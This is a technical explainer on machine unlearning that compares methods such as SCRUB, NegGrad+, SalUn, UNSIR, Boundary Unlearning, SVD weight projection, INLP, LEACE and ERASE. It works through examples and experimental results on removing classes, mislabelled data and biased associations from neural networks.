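Some social biases come from texts that anyone could identify, such as racist jokes. But often the bias is an association between words that builds up over many documents, none of which is objectionable. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 accurate biographies of nurses, 900 of women and 100 of men. A model trained on it will tend to write "she" after "the nurse". Deleting 800 biographies of women would balance the numbers, but any 800 would do. Deleting all 1,000 would also remove the association, along with most of what the model learned about nurses. There are therefore many possible forget sets and no natural S-full.

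The C4 study found a real association of this sort. The researchers gave a question-answering model 294,000 questions that each named people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". In C4 itself, 73.2% of the words expressing a sentiment in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in articles from the *New York Times* and zero in articles from Al Jazeera. The researchers note that they have not shown that these word counts caused the model's bias.

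C4 has about 1.2 million sentiment words in paragraphs mentioning "Arab", of which about 412,000 are negative. Raising the positive share to 73.2% would require deleting about 123,000 of the negative words, or 30%. Many of the deleted words would probably come from accurate reports of wars and attacks. A model trained on the remaining text might associate "Arab" with more positive language but contain less information about the recent history of the Middle East.

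Isonuma and Titov's experiments also provide weak evidence that the bias is diffuse. They measured the effect of each corpus on how well the model predicted sentences with gender stereotypes about occupations. The corpora differed a lot in their effect on toxic text but much less in their effect on these sentences, so no single corpus stood out as the source of the bias. The evidence is weak because a few documents within each corpus could still be responsible.

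### Generators and moderation classifiers

Forgetting toxic text has opposite effects on a model that writes text and a model that moderates it. A language model learns to predict the next word of its training text, so each toxic comment makes it a little more likely to write something similar. If it trained only on the million comments and imitated them faithfully, about one in a hundred comments it wrote would be toxic. Removing all 10,000 toxic comments from its training should bring that close to zero.

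A moderation classifier is trained on the same comments with labels attached, and it needs the toxic ones to learn what to catch. If it were retrained without any of the 10,000, every remaining comment would be labelled "harmless" and it would learn to give that answer to everything, just as the network retrained without cats never answered "cat". In the Jigsaw experiment of *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, deleting profane comments made a classifier worse at detecting profanity, and deleting all of them also made it worse at detecting other toxic comments. By the usual measure of class unlearning this is a success, but a website using the classifier would end up with more abuse on its pages.

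A developer may still have good reason to make a moderation classifier forget some of its training data. If annotators wrongly marked thousands of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, the developer should put those tweets and their labels in the forget set and the real insults in the retain set.

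## Removing a class by further training

The most direct way to use a forget set is to train the network further. Methods differ in which examples they train on, which answers count as correct and which weights they change. The evidence for these methods is experimental, mostly from tests on small images.

### Fine-tuning, gradient ascent and NegGrad+

Fine-tuning, the simplest method, continues training on the retain set alone, in the hope that the network will forget the class left out. Results on a whole CIFAR-10 class vary widely. Kurmanji and colleagues fine-tuned a network for ten epochs (full passes through the data), and it still recognised every picture in the forget set. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that their fine-tuned network still recognised 68% of them. In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a different network with a large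 step size, and it recognised only 0.22%.

The size of the steps probably explains much of the difference. A network that already classifies every retained picture correctly has almost no errors left to correct, so fine-tuning with small steps hardly changes its weights. Larger steps change them more, but Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning took much longer than the other shortcuts they compared. Membership inference attacks still succeeded fairly often against the fine-tuned network.

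Gradient ascent uses only the forget set and increases the network's errors on it. Error is usually measured by the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. In normal training, the steps become smaller as p approaches 1 and the loss falls towards zero. In gradient ascent, the loss can grow without limit (it is 4.6 when p is 1% and 9.2 when p is 0.01%), so the steps stay large and damage weights that other classes depend on. Fan and colleagues removed a CIFAR-10 class this way in about eight seconds, but accuracy on test pictures fell to 38%, compared with 92% for the retrained network.

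NegGrad+ combines the two methods. Kurmanji and colleagues proposed it as a stronger baseline than gradient ascent alone. It needs the original network and labelled examples from both sets, and each update changes the weights to reduce

L = β · (average loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) · (average loss on the forget set).

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the retain set and the forget set. In the larger experiments it was 0.9999, which gives the retain set 9,999 times the weight of the forget set. Training quickly became unstable when β was small. After five epochs at 0.9999, a network misclassified 91% of the pictures in the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. The same procedure worked badly on celebrities' faces, where the network misclassified only 15% of the forgotten person's pictures.

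### How SCRUB works

SCRUB also pushes on the forget set and pulls on the retain set, but it measures the push against the original network's answers instead of the labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original network, called the teacher, and changes a second copy, called the student. For a picture x, let

d(x) = KL(teacher's probabilities for x ‖ student's probabilities for x).

The two copies start out identical, so d is zero for every picture. Training then changes the student's weights to minimise

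(α/N_r) Σ d(x_r) + (γ/N_r) Σ ℓ(x_r, y_r) − (1/N_f) Σ d(x_f).

The first two sums run over the N_r examples in the retain set and the last over the N_f examples in the forget set. The first term keeps the student's answers on retained pictures close to the teacher's. The second is the cross-entropy loss ℓ, which keeps those answers correct. The third has a minus sign, so minimising the expression drives the student away from the teacher on the forget set. The constants α and γ weight the first two terms.

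Take the cat picture from the earlier example, to which the original network gave 90% "cat", 5% "dog" and 5% for all other labels together. Suppose the student has already moved to 60%, 25% and 15%. Then

d = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.25) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.15) ≈ 0.230 nats.

A network computes a score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. The quickest way to increase d is to change each score in proportion to the student's probability minus the teacher's. In this example, that lowers the "cat" score by 0.30 and raises "dog" by 0.20 and "other" by 0.10. If one step changed the scores by these amounts, the student would give the picture 48.5% "cat", 33.3% "dog" and 18.1% "other", and d would rise to 0.396.

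If the student reaches 1%, 80% and 19%, d is about 3.84. It would be the same at 1%, 19% and 80%, because the teacher gave "dog" and "other" equal probabilities. The retrained model in the earlier example, however, gave "dog" a clearly higher probability than "other". The forget-set term rewards distance from the original network but does not move the student towards the retrained one.

SCRUB alternates between two steps because Kurmanji and colleagues found that doing both at once made the loss oscillate. It trains for one epoch on the forget set, which pushes the student away from the teacher, then for one on the retain set, which repairs the damage. It finishes with extra epochs on the retain set if needed. To remove a whole CIFAR-10 class from one network, they ran five epochs in this order: forget, retain, forget, retain, retain. The forget set had 4,000 pictures in batches of 512, and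 the retain set had 36,000 in batches of 128, so there were about 16 updates on the forget set and about 850 on the retain set.

The order of the forget and retain epochs matters. Leaving out the retain epochs lowered accuracy on all kinds of pictures. With too few forget epochs, the student recovered its ability to classify the forget set, and without the final retain epochs, it never reached a good balance between forgetting and accuracy. The values of α and γ mattered less, since the error on retained pictures stayed low when each ranged from 0.1 to 3.

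The "rewind" step is for privacy requests, where too high an error on the forget set can expose the deleted examples. The researchers save a copy of the student after every epoch and set aside pictures of the same kind as the forget set, such as other dogs if the forget set is all dogs, that the network never trained on. When training ends, they measure the student's error on these unseen pictures and go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to it, so that the deleted pictures have about the same error as unseen ones.

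This avoids retraining a network just to find out what the error should be, but it needs unseen examples of the right kind. It also helps only when the final error on the forget set is too high, because an earlier copy is unlikely to be better if the error is already too low.

### What the SCRUB experiments found

Kurmanji and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a set of photographs of ten celebrities reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They tested two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, both pretrained on a related dataset with 100 classes. The forget set was either one whole class (dogs in CIFAR-10, one person in Lacuna-10) or 100 pictures from that class. Smaller tests used five classes with 100 training pictures each and removed 25 pictures from one class. They ran each experiment three times.

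The "bias removal" test measures the forget error, the share of forget-set pictures that the network labels wrongly. A higher forget error is better, as long as the errors on retained and test pictures stay low. A score of 100% means that the network no longer labels any of the dogs in the forget set as dogs. The test involves no toxic text or social bias.

The table shows the bias-removal results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. EU-k retrains only the last block of layers from scratch, using the retain set. Bad-T trains the student to imitate a second, deliberately poor teacher on the forget set.

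| Method | Whole class: forget error | Whole class: test error | 100 pictures: forget error | 100 pictures: test error | Speed on whole class, relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0% | 16.6% | 0% | 17.4% | – |
| Retrained network | 100% | 14.7% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 16.4% | 0% | 17.4% | 3.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 91.3% | 17.8% | 53.7% | 22.7% | 3.4 |
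| EU-k | 98.8% | 18.7% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 1.4 |
| Bad-T | 94.7% | 19.6% | 34.7% | 23.5% | 19.1 |
| SCRUB | 100% | 15.7% | 70.3% | 18.0% | 7.8 |

When removing the whole class, SCRUB matched the retrained network's forget error, and its test error was only about one percentage point higher. On the celebrity's face, SCRUB reached 100% forget error with both networks, while NegGrad+ reached only 15% and 7%.

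The results with 100 pictures are harder to interpret. The retrained network misclassified about 30% of the removed dogs, since it could still learn from the other 3,900. SCRUB misclassified 70%, which is above the target for untraining but below the maximum, which is the target for bias removal. In the other three combinations of dataset and network, NegGrad+ had a higher forget error than SCRUB, such as 45% against 29% on CIFAR-10 with All-CNN, but also a higher test error. When only part of a class was removed, SCRUB's main advantage was therefore lower test error rather than more forgetting.

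The clearest success was on mislabelled data. In the small test described earlier, SCRUB reduced confusion between aeroplanes and cars almost to the retrained level, while NegGrad+ still confused them on 69 of 200 test pictures. A larger test swapped the labels of 2,000 pictures from each class. The original ResNet-18 then confused the two classes on 356 of 2,000 test pictures, the retrained network on 31 and SCRUB on 30. NegGrad+ reduced the confusions to 46 but mostly replaced them with other errors, and its total error rate on aeroplanes and cars was 41%, compared with 31% before unlearning.

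In the privacy test on 100 dogs with ResNet-18, SCRUB's forget error was 72%, compared with 29% for retraining. Rewinding reduced SCRUB's error to an average of 19%, with a standard deviation of nearly 15 points between runs. This was the only case in the main privacy comparison in which rewinding changed anything. When the whole class is removed, the network fails on seen and unseen dogs alike, so there is nothing to correct. For All-CNN, the paper's appendix gives slightly different attack results from those quoted earlier, with attack accuracy falling from 69% to 51%, but SCRUB came close to retraining in both sets of results.

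The researchers removed one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from the largest network, which had about 138 million weights. SCRUB again reached a forget error of 100%, with a test error of 38.3%, compared with 36.9% for retraining. NegGrad+ made the network forget only half the class and had a test error of 43.2%.

SCRUB was between five and eight times faster than retraining on CIFAR-10, but only two to three times faster on the celebrity photographs. Some competing methods saved no time. Fisher forgetting, which adds noise directly to the weights, took more than ten times as long as retraining in some tests.

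### Changing the measure of distance

The 2025 variant f-SCRUB keeps SCRUB's design but changes how it measures the gap between teacher and student. Bagheri, Karimian and Aminian, in *f-SCRUB*, replace the KL divergence with other f-divergences, a family of measures with the form

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) · f(P(x)/Q(x)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t · ln t gives the KL divergence again. Choosing f(t) = (√t − 1)²/2 gives the squared Hellinger distance, which equals 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)) and can never exceed 1.

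The difference shows up when forgetting is nearly complete. For the student that gave the cat picture 1%, 80% and 19%, the KL divergence from the teacher is 3.84 and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.61. If the student moves to 0%, 80% and 20%, the KL divergence becomes infinite, while the squared Hellinger distance rises only to 0.70. In principle, a bounded measure should make runaway forgetting less likely, though it might also leave the forgetting unfinished.

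There is some evidence that the choice of f-divergence matters in practice, but it comes from image generators. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* found that the choice affects the size of the training steps and how the method converges. A version based on the Hellinger distance consistently did better than the usual mean squared error in several scenarios. *f-FUM* (2026) applies the idea to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

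### UNSIR: noise in place of the forgotten pictures

Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB all train on the forget set, so a company that has already deleted those images cannot use these methods. *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021) introduces UNSIR, which uses artificial noise in place of the forget set. It needs the original network, the label of the class to be removed and some retained data.

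To remove cats, UNSIR first creates an array of random pixels N and adjusts the pixels while leaving the network's weights w alone. Each step increases the network's error when "cat" counts as the correct answer:

N ← N + η · ∇_N ℓ(f(N; w), "cat"),

where f(N; w) is the network's answer to the noise and η is the step size. The result is a pattern that the network considers very unlike a cat. UNSIR then trains the network on this noise with the label "cat". To fit such an unsuitable example, the network has to change the weights behind that label a great deal, which overwrites much of what it learned from real cats. *MUBox* (2025), a framework for evaluating unlearning methods, calls this the "impair" stage. In the "repair" stage, a few epochs on the retain set restore accuracy on the other classes.

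Tarun and colleagues report that their method removes several classes in about as many updates as it takes to remove one, but NegGrad+ and SCRUB have to process more examples as the forget set grows.

UNSIR is limited because its noise represents a label rather than particular examples. *MUBox* accordingly lists it as a method for whole classes. It could not remove the photographer's 50 cats while keeping the other 4,950, and it has no obvious way to remove automobiles from a network trained only on the broader label they share with other vehicles. Unlabelled toxic comments raise the same problem. A related method, GKT, also replaces the retained pictures in the repair stage with noise that the network classifies easily, so it needs no original data.

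### Boundary Unlearning: moving pictures to the nearest class

Chen and colleagues based their method on how networks retrained without a class classify pictures from that class. Most of the pictures fall near the boundaries of other classes, often in one particular class, much as the retrained network in *Deep Unlearning* labeled many cats as dogs. Training a network on random labels does not follow this pattern and may teach it to label a cat as a ship.

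The first of their two methods, Boundary Shrink, looks for a more plausible wrong label. It changes each forgotten picture x, whose true label is y, in the direction that increases the original network's error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x ℓ(x, y; w)).

The number ε sets how much each pixel changes. If the original network classifies the altered picture of a cat as a dog, the method labels the unaltered picture "dog". It then trains the network on all the pictures to be forgotten, with their new labels, for ten epochs with very small steps.

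Boundary Expanding needs no search. It adds an extra output to the network, trains the network to assign every picture in the forget set to that output, and then deletes the output. The network can then choose only among the original labels, but its "cat" output should respond only weakly to cats. Both methods need the original network and the forget set, and neither trains on the retain set.

Chen and colleagues tested Boundary Shrink and Boundary Expanding on CIFAR-10 and on faces of ten celebrities from the VGGFace2 collection. After Boundary Shrink, the CIFAR-10 network still recognised 5.9% of the forgotten training pictures, compared with 9.0% after Boundary Expanding and 10.4% after training on random labels. Accuracy on test pictures from the remaining classes was 83.1% with Shrink and 85.7% with retraining. On CIFAR-10, Expanding took about one-thirtieth of the time needed for retraining,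 while Shrink took about a fifth.

The main failure is incomplete forgetting. It was worse when Fan and colleagues tried both methods with ResNet-18, which still recognised about 20% of the forgotten class. Boundary Shrink's nearest-class labels make sense only when a whole class has to be removed. When Fan and colleagues used it to forget a random half of the training set, test accuracy fell to 83.7%, compared with 91.7% for retraining.

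### SalUn: changing only some of the weights

SalUn limits the damage by leaving many weights unchanged. It needs the original network, the forget set and the retain set. Before unlearning starts, it computes how strongly each weight affects the loss on the forget set and turns the result into a mask m:

m_i = 1 if |∂ℓ_f/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise.

Here θ_i is a weight, ℓ_f is the average loss on the forget set and γ is a threshold (unrelated to the γ in SCRUB). The usual threshold is the median, so half the weights can change. If four weights had gradients of 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.02, SalUn would update the first two and freeze the others.

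It then gives each forgotten picture a random wrong label y′ and minimises

(average loss on the forget set with labels y′) + α · (average loss on the retain set with the true labels),

multiplying every update by the mask. Fan and colleagues compared it with several other methods on removing a whole CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18.

| Method | Forgotten pictures still recognised | Accuracy on test pictures | Minutes |
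|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 92.5% | 41.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 68.3% | 94.8% | 2.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.1% | 38.2% | 0.1 |
| Random labels, no mask | 10.7% | 94.5% | 2.5 |
| Boundary Shrink | 20.4% | 91.9% | 0.4 |
| Boundary Expanding | 20.9% | 91.9% | 0.3 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0% | 92.3% | 2.3 |
| SalUn | 0.1% | 94.6% | 2.5 |

SalUn and ℓ1-sparse both made the model forget almost the whole class with no loss of test accuracy. ℓ1-sparse is the simpler method, which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. Both differed from retraining by an average of 0.56 percentage points across four measures, including a membership inference test. These results therefore do not show that removing a whole class requires SalUn's mask.

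The mask helped more when the forget set was a random tenth of the training pictures. It reduced the average gap between random-label training and retraining from 7.15 points to 1.15. It barely helped gradient ascent on the same task, where the gap fell from 4.12 points to 4.06. When the forget set was half the training set, SalUn's accuracy on the retained pictures fell from 100% to 94.3%.

The main risk is a badly chosen threshold. If too many weights can change, the network forgets things it should keep, and if too few can, it does not forget enough. The best threshold lets a smaller share of the weights change when the forget set is larger. Fan and colleagues saw the same trade-off when trying to stop an image generator from drawing aeroplanes. Freezing 10% of the weights removed the aeroplanes but made the other images worse, while freezing 90% left the aeroplanes in place.

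They also used SalUn to stop Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, from producing nudity. The forget set was 800 images that the model had generated from the prompt "a photo of a nude person". They then trained the model to respond to this prompt as it would to one for a person wearing clothes. An automatic detector found fewer nude body parts after SalUn than after two competing methods. This is evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but the researchers never identified the original training images that had led it to produce nudity, and they had no Stable Diffusion model retrained without such images for comparison.

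### Where these methods stand now

The classifier scores above come from papers published in 2023 and the networks are small by current standards, but researchers still build on the methods. *WSS-CL* (2025), for instance, starts from the idea of changing only the most relevant weights and describes SalUn as one of the most advanced techniques of this type.

*Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) reported better results for plain fine-tuning than Kurmanji and colleagues did. It tested unlearning on ResNet-18 as a way to correct mislabelled data. Fine-tuning was a strong method for most kinds of "closed-set" noise, in which an image has the wrong label but the right one is among the dataset's classes. In SCRUB's small test with aeroplanes and cars, ten epochs of fine-tuning had only reduced the confusions from 92 to 79. The two experiments used different data and settings, so their results do not directly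 contradict each other, but beating a single fine-tuning run is weak evidence for a new method.

*Forget or Fine-tune?* found that moving a model towards the retrained model could do more harm than good with "open-set" noise, in which the picture belongs to none of the classes. The retrained model, which the other papers use as the standard for success, is therefore not always the most useful one.

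The time saved seems to grow with the dataset. On 310,000 photographs of food, unlearning took 41 minutes and retraining took 422. Unlearning still brought substantial gains when only some of the mislabelled pictures were found. The experiments did not test what happens when clean examples end up in the forget set. For toxic comments, this could be a more serious mistake than missing some bad examples, because classifiers flag so many harmless comments.

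## Removing a class by editing weights and features directly

Some methods calculate the whole change to a network from a small sample of pictures and apply it at once. Further training instead changes the network in many small steps, and someone has to choose the step size and decide when to stop. The one-step methods change either the weights or the features, which are the numbers a network computes from a picture on the way to its answer.

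### Projecting a class out of the weights

The method in *Deep Unlearning*, by Sangamesh Kodge, Gobinda Saha and Kaushik Roy, changes the weights. Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, called activations, and multiplies them by its weights. If the list has 500 numbers, each picture is a point in a space with 500 dimensions. Cat pictures tend to lie along certain directions in that space, and other animals share some of them. The method tries to remove only the directions that are peculiar to cats. For each layer, it takes these steps:

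1. Run a sample of cat pictures and a sample of other pictures through the network, and record the activations in two tables.
2. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to each table. SVD finds a set of perpendicular directions and the share p of the total squared activation that lies along each one.
3. Give each direction an importance between 0 and 1, λ = αp / ((α − 1)p + 1). A larger α gives more importance to minor directions, and each table has its own α.
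4. Combine the directions U and their importances Λ into a matrix P = UΛUᵀ, which keeps each part of an activation in proportion to its importance. This gives P_f for the cats and P_r for the rest.
5. Take out what the two have in common: P_dis = P_f(I − P_r), where I is the identity matrix.
6. Replace the layer's weights θ with θ(I − P_dis)ᵀ. This has the same effect as removing the cat-only part of the activations before they reach the layer.

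The program repeats steps 3 to 6 for several values of α and keeps the version that best combines low accuracy on cats with high accuracy on everything else.

In a small example, a layer has two inputs, one for fur and one for a cat's face. The sampled dogs all give (2, 0), so for the retained pictures fur has an importance of 1 and the face has an importance of 0. A picture of a cat from behind also gives (2, 0), and a close-up of another cat's face gives (0, 2). Each input therefore has half of the cats' total activation, and with α = 3 each gets an importance of 0.75. Removing the part shared with the retained pictures leaves 0.75 · (1 − 1) = 0 for fur and 0.75 · (1 − 0) = 0.75 for the face. The edit therefore leaves every weight on fur unchanged and multiplies every weight on the face by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

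Suppose the "cat" output gives the fur feature a weight of 0.4 and the face feature a weight of 2, while the "dog" output gives them weights of 1 and 0. A picture with both activations at 1 scores 2.4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". After the edit, it scores 0.9 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", so the network classifies it as a dog. A picture of a dog that activates only the fur feature, also at 1, scores 0.4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" both before and after the edit.

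Kodge and colleagues also tested the edit on a small network that sorted two-dimensional points into four clusters. After the edit removed one cluster, the network classified 97.43% of the remaining test points correctly, compared with 97.33% for a retrained network. The edited network assigned the removed cluster's region to the neighbouring clusters.

On CIFAR-10, the edited ResNet-18 recognised an average of 0.03% of the forgotten class, and its accuracy on the other classes was 94.19%, about half a percentage point below that of a retrained model. The method also removed a class from a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, using only 500 pictures of that class and one picture from each of the other 999. The transformer then recognised 0.2% of the forgotten class, and its accuracy on the other classes fell from 80.01% to 78.47%. SSD, which also edits weights in one step, did slightly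 better with ten retained pictures per class, but with one per class its accuracy on the other classes dropped to 55%. The researchers had no retrained ImageNet model to compare with because training one would have taken too much compute.

These averages don't show the serious damage to similar classes. When the researchers removed the Tibetan terrier, one of 118 dog breeds in ImageNet, the transformer's overall accuracy on retained classes was 78.92%, but its accuracy on the five classes it most often confused with Tibetan terriers fell from 80.8% to 54.4%. In an older network, VGG11, accuracy on the five most confused classes fell from 63.6% to 14.4%. Step 5 can only protect directions that appear in the retained sample. When the researchers removed cats from a CIFAR-10 network and left dogs out of that sample, accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points. When they left out any other class instead,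 accuracy on that class fell by less than two points.

The method also needs the forgotten and retained pictures to lie in clearly different directions, so it is unsuitable for removing the photographer's 50 cats. Results for removing several classes at once are mixed. Kodge and colleagues removed five related CIFAR-100 classes from ResNet-18, which then recognised 2.33% of the pictures in those classes. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three CIFAR-10 classes in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, and the network still recognised 57% of the pictures it was supposed to forget.

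### Concept erasure: INLP and LEACE

Concept erasure edits features so that a chosen attribute, such as the gender of the person a text describes, can no longer be predicted from them. Researchers usually check this by freezing the features and training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the features. If the probe predicts the attribute well, the features still contain it.

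Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, use such classifiers to make the edit as well. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), first trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features x. The classifier's weights w point in the direction it relies on, and INLP removes that direction:

x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.

If w is (3, 4) and x is (2, 1), then w·x is 10 and w·w is 25, so x′ is (2, 1) − 0.4 · (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's score for x′ is 3 · 0.8 − 4 · 0.6 = 0, and every other x also gets a score of 0 after the edit. One round is rarely enough, because other directions carry some of the same information. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the edited features, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer.

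Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They took the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly at first, but after 35 rounds of INLP its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance. The directions INLP learned worked much better than hand-picked ones. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left a linear classifier with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

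INLP removes at least one dimension per round, and some of what it removes is useful for other things. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to do the job in one calculation. They proved that linear predictors can learn nothing about an attribute, in a sense made exact below, if and only if every group has the same average features. It is therefore enough to make the averages equal. For an attribute with two values, their formula reduces to

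r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The fraction measures how far x lies from the overall average towards one of the groups, and the edit moves x back by that much. Suppose two groups of equal size have averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the two features are uncorrelated. LEACE then sets the first feature to 2 for everyone and leaves the second alone. Of all the edits of this linear type that equalise the averages, LEACE changes the features least, measured by the average squared distance.

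LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues used both methods to remove the distinction between 18 parts of speech from BERT, an early language model that represents each piece of text with 768 numbers. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

To erase an attribute from a whole network, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, calculating each edit from the already edited output of the layer before. When they erased part-of-speech information from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions instead left the error at 0.69. Even the smallest possible edit harms a model's predictions when the model relies on the attribute for its main task.

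### What the guarantee covers

LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the features and always gives the same answer. This holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy, but it assumes that the averages used for the edit are the true ones. These averages may no longer match new data that come from a different source.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier to guessing, a small neural network still recovered the gender association of 85.0% of the words. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier would ruin the features, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

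Some linear rules can also still tell the groups apart after LEACE. Suppose a feature equals 1 for everyone in group B. In group A it equals 0 for nine people out of ten and 10 for the tenth, so both groups have an average of 1. LEACE would leave this feature unchanged. But a rule that assigns everything below 0.5 to group A is right 95% of the time if the groups are equally large. LEACE's guarantee still holds, because it covers only convex losses and accuracy is not one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that equal averages do not force AUROC to 50%. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other.

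An attribute can also survive within subgroups. If a feature is higher for women among nurses and lower for women among surgeons, the two differences can cancel out in the overall average, but anyone who knows a person's profession could still use the feature to guess their gender. Ravfogel and colleagues reduce this problem by training each round's classifier on people from a single profession. Differences within a profession matter for debiasing language models because the aim is often equal treatment within each profession.

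### Whether an edit can be undone

In *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, Allouah and colleagues object to this whole approach. They call changes to a model's internal representations "potentially reversible" and point out that concept erasure requires access to the model's internals and must be done separately for each model, whereas deleting data affects every model later trained on the dataset.

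The first objection is right about anyone who has the weights. In the cat example, the SVD edit multiplied the weights on the face by 0.25, so multiplying them by 4 restores the original network exactly. INLP and LEACE discard information from the features they edit, but the layers before the edit still compute it, and anyone with the model can read it there. Customers who only receive a hosted model's edited features can't reverse the weight edit or read the earlier features.

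Further training can also bring a class back. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained networks on five pictures of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class and measured how long they took to recognise 90% of its test pictures. Networks edited with SSD reached 90% in 25 to 35 epochs in all three runs, and were still at least 79% accurate on the other classes. Seven of ten retrained networks reached 90%, after 44 to 48 epochs, and those seven were then between 36% and 58% accurate on the other classes. The SSD networks had therefore kept something that made the class easier to relearn. The experiment did not include the SVD edit, INLP or LEACE.

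The second objection is also correct, but it applies equally to SCRUB and every other method that changes a finished model. A company that edits its network but keeps the cat pictures in its training data will have to repeat the edit for the next network. Deleting the pictures avoids this, as long as the company wants a network trained without cats.

### What retrained networks can still tell apart

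Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, tested what networks can still do after a class has been removed. They consider a service that sends its customers features instead of labels. If a person asks a face recognition service to delete them, the service could retrain its network without their photographs. But a customer with photographs of that person could still train a new classifier on the features, and it might recognise them.

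The researchers retrained networks without certain classes, then trained a linear probe on the networks' features using labelled pictures of every class, including the missing ones. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the probe correctly classified 75.50% of the test pictures from the missing classes, compared with 4.61% when it used features from an untrained network with random weights. Training on the other classes therefore gave the network features that also separate the missing ones.

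Other experiments show the same effect, but its size varies. Gao and colleagues removed a single class and found that a probe on the retrained network recognised 77% of that class's images on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100, compared with 75% for the original CIFAR-100 network. When they removed three CIFAR-10 classes, the probe recognised 67% of the images in those classes. When they removed 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it recognised 30%.

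This happens because features learned for one task transfer to others. A network trained to tell dogs from deer and horses develops features for fur, ears and the shape of the muzzle. Cats have their own combination of these features, so a new classifier only has to learn to recognize that combination. The more finely a network distinguishes the classes it was trained on, the easier it probably is to pick out the missing class.

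Cai and colleagues tested 66 combinations of dataset, network and number of forgotten classes, and found that probes recovered more of the forgotten classes from more accurate networks. Comparisons between datasets are weak evidence, because some datasets have classes that any network would find easy to separate. But recovery also rose during retraining as the network became more accurate, which can't be explained by differences between datasets.

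The retrained network never trained on the deleted pictures, so these results don't mean that the pictures left a trace in it. If the retrained model is the standard, a probe on CIFAR-10 should recognise 77%, and the 62% that Gao and colleagues found after the SVD edit is too low. Cai and colleagues apply a stricter standard, "knowledge deletion", under which no new classifier should be able to recognise the class. Both methods fail that standard, but the SVD edit comes closer to meeting it than retraining does.

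### Moving forgotten features onto other classes

To meet the stricter standard, Cai and colleagues developed ERASE, which leaves the network unchanged and edits the features before the service releases them. It disguises each cat as a member of some other class. The edit has five steps:

1. Remove the parts of the features that the network's final layer ignores, because a probe could use them.
2. If the network classifies the picture as a cat, choose one of the remaining classes at random as its target. The same picture always gets the same target.
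3. Estimate where the target class lies and how its features spread out. ERASE works out the location from the final layer's weights and the spread from the cats' own features, so it needs no pictures of the target class.
4. Move the cat's features to the target class by Gaussian optimal transport.
5. If necessary, move the features slightly further so that the final layer gives the target's label with high confidence. Ordinary pictures go through this step too, so that it does not give the cats away.

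Gaussian optimal transport turns one bell-shaped cloud of points into another while moving the points as little as possible on average. With a single feature, it keeps each point the same number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose cats have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the target class has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A cat at 7 is one standard deviation above average, so it moves to 2. With many features, the rule is

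u = m_k + Γ(z − m_c),

where z is the cat's features after step 1, m_c and m_k are the averages of the cats and the target class, and Γ is a matrix that gives the cats the target's spread. Different cats stay different after the move, so the features remain useful for new tasks. Replacing every cat with one standard "dog" would lose those differences.

Before any deletion request arrives, the service must store one average and one covariance matrix, calculated over all classes with equal weight. It also needs the training pictures of the forgotten class to calculate the edit, but can delete them afterwards. A second version, ERASE-M, stores the number of training pictures, the average and the spread for every class, so it does not have to estimate the target.

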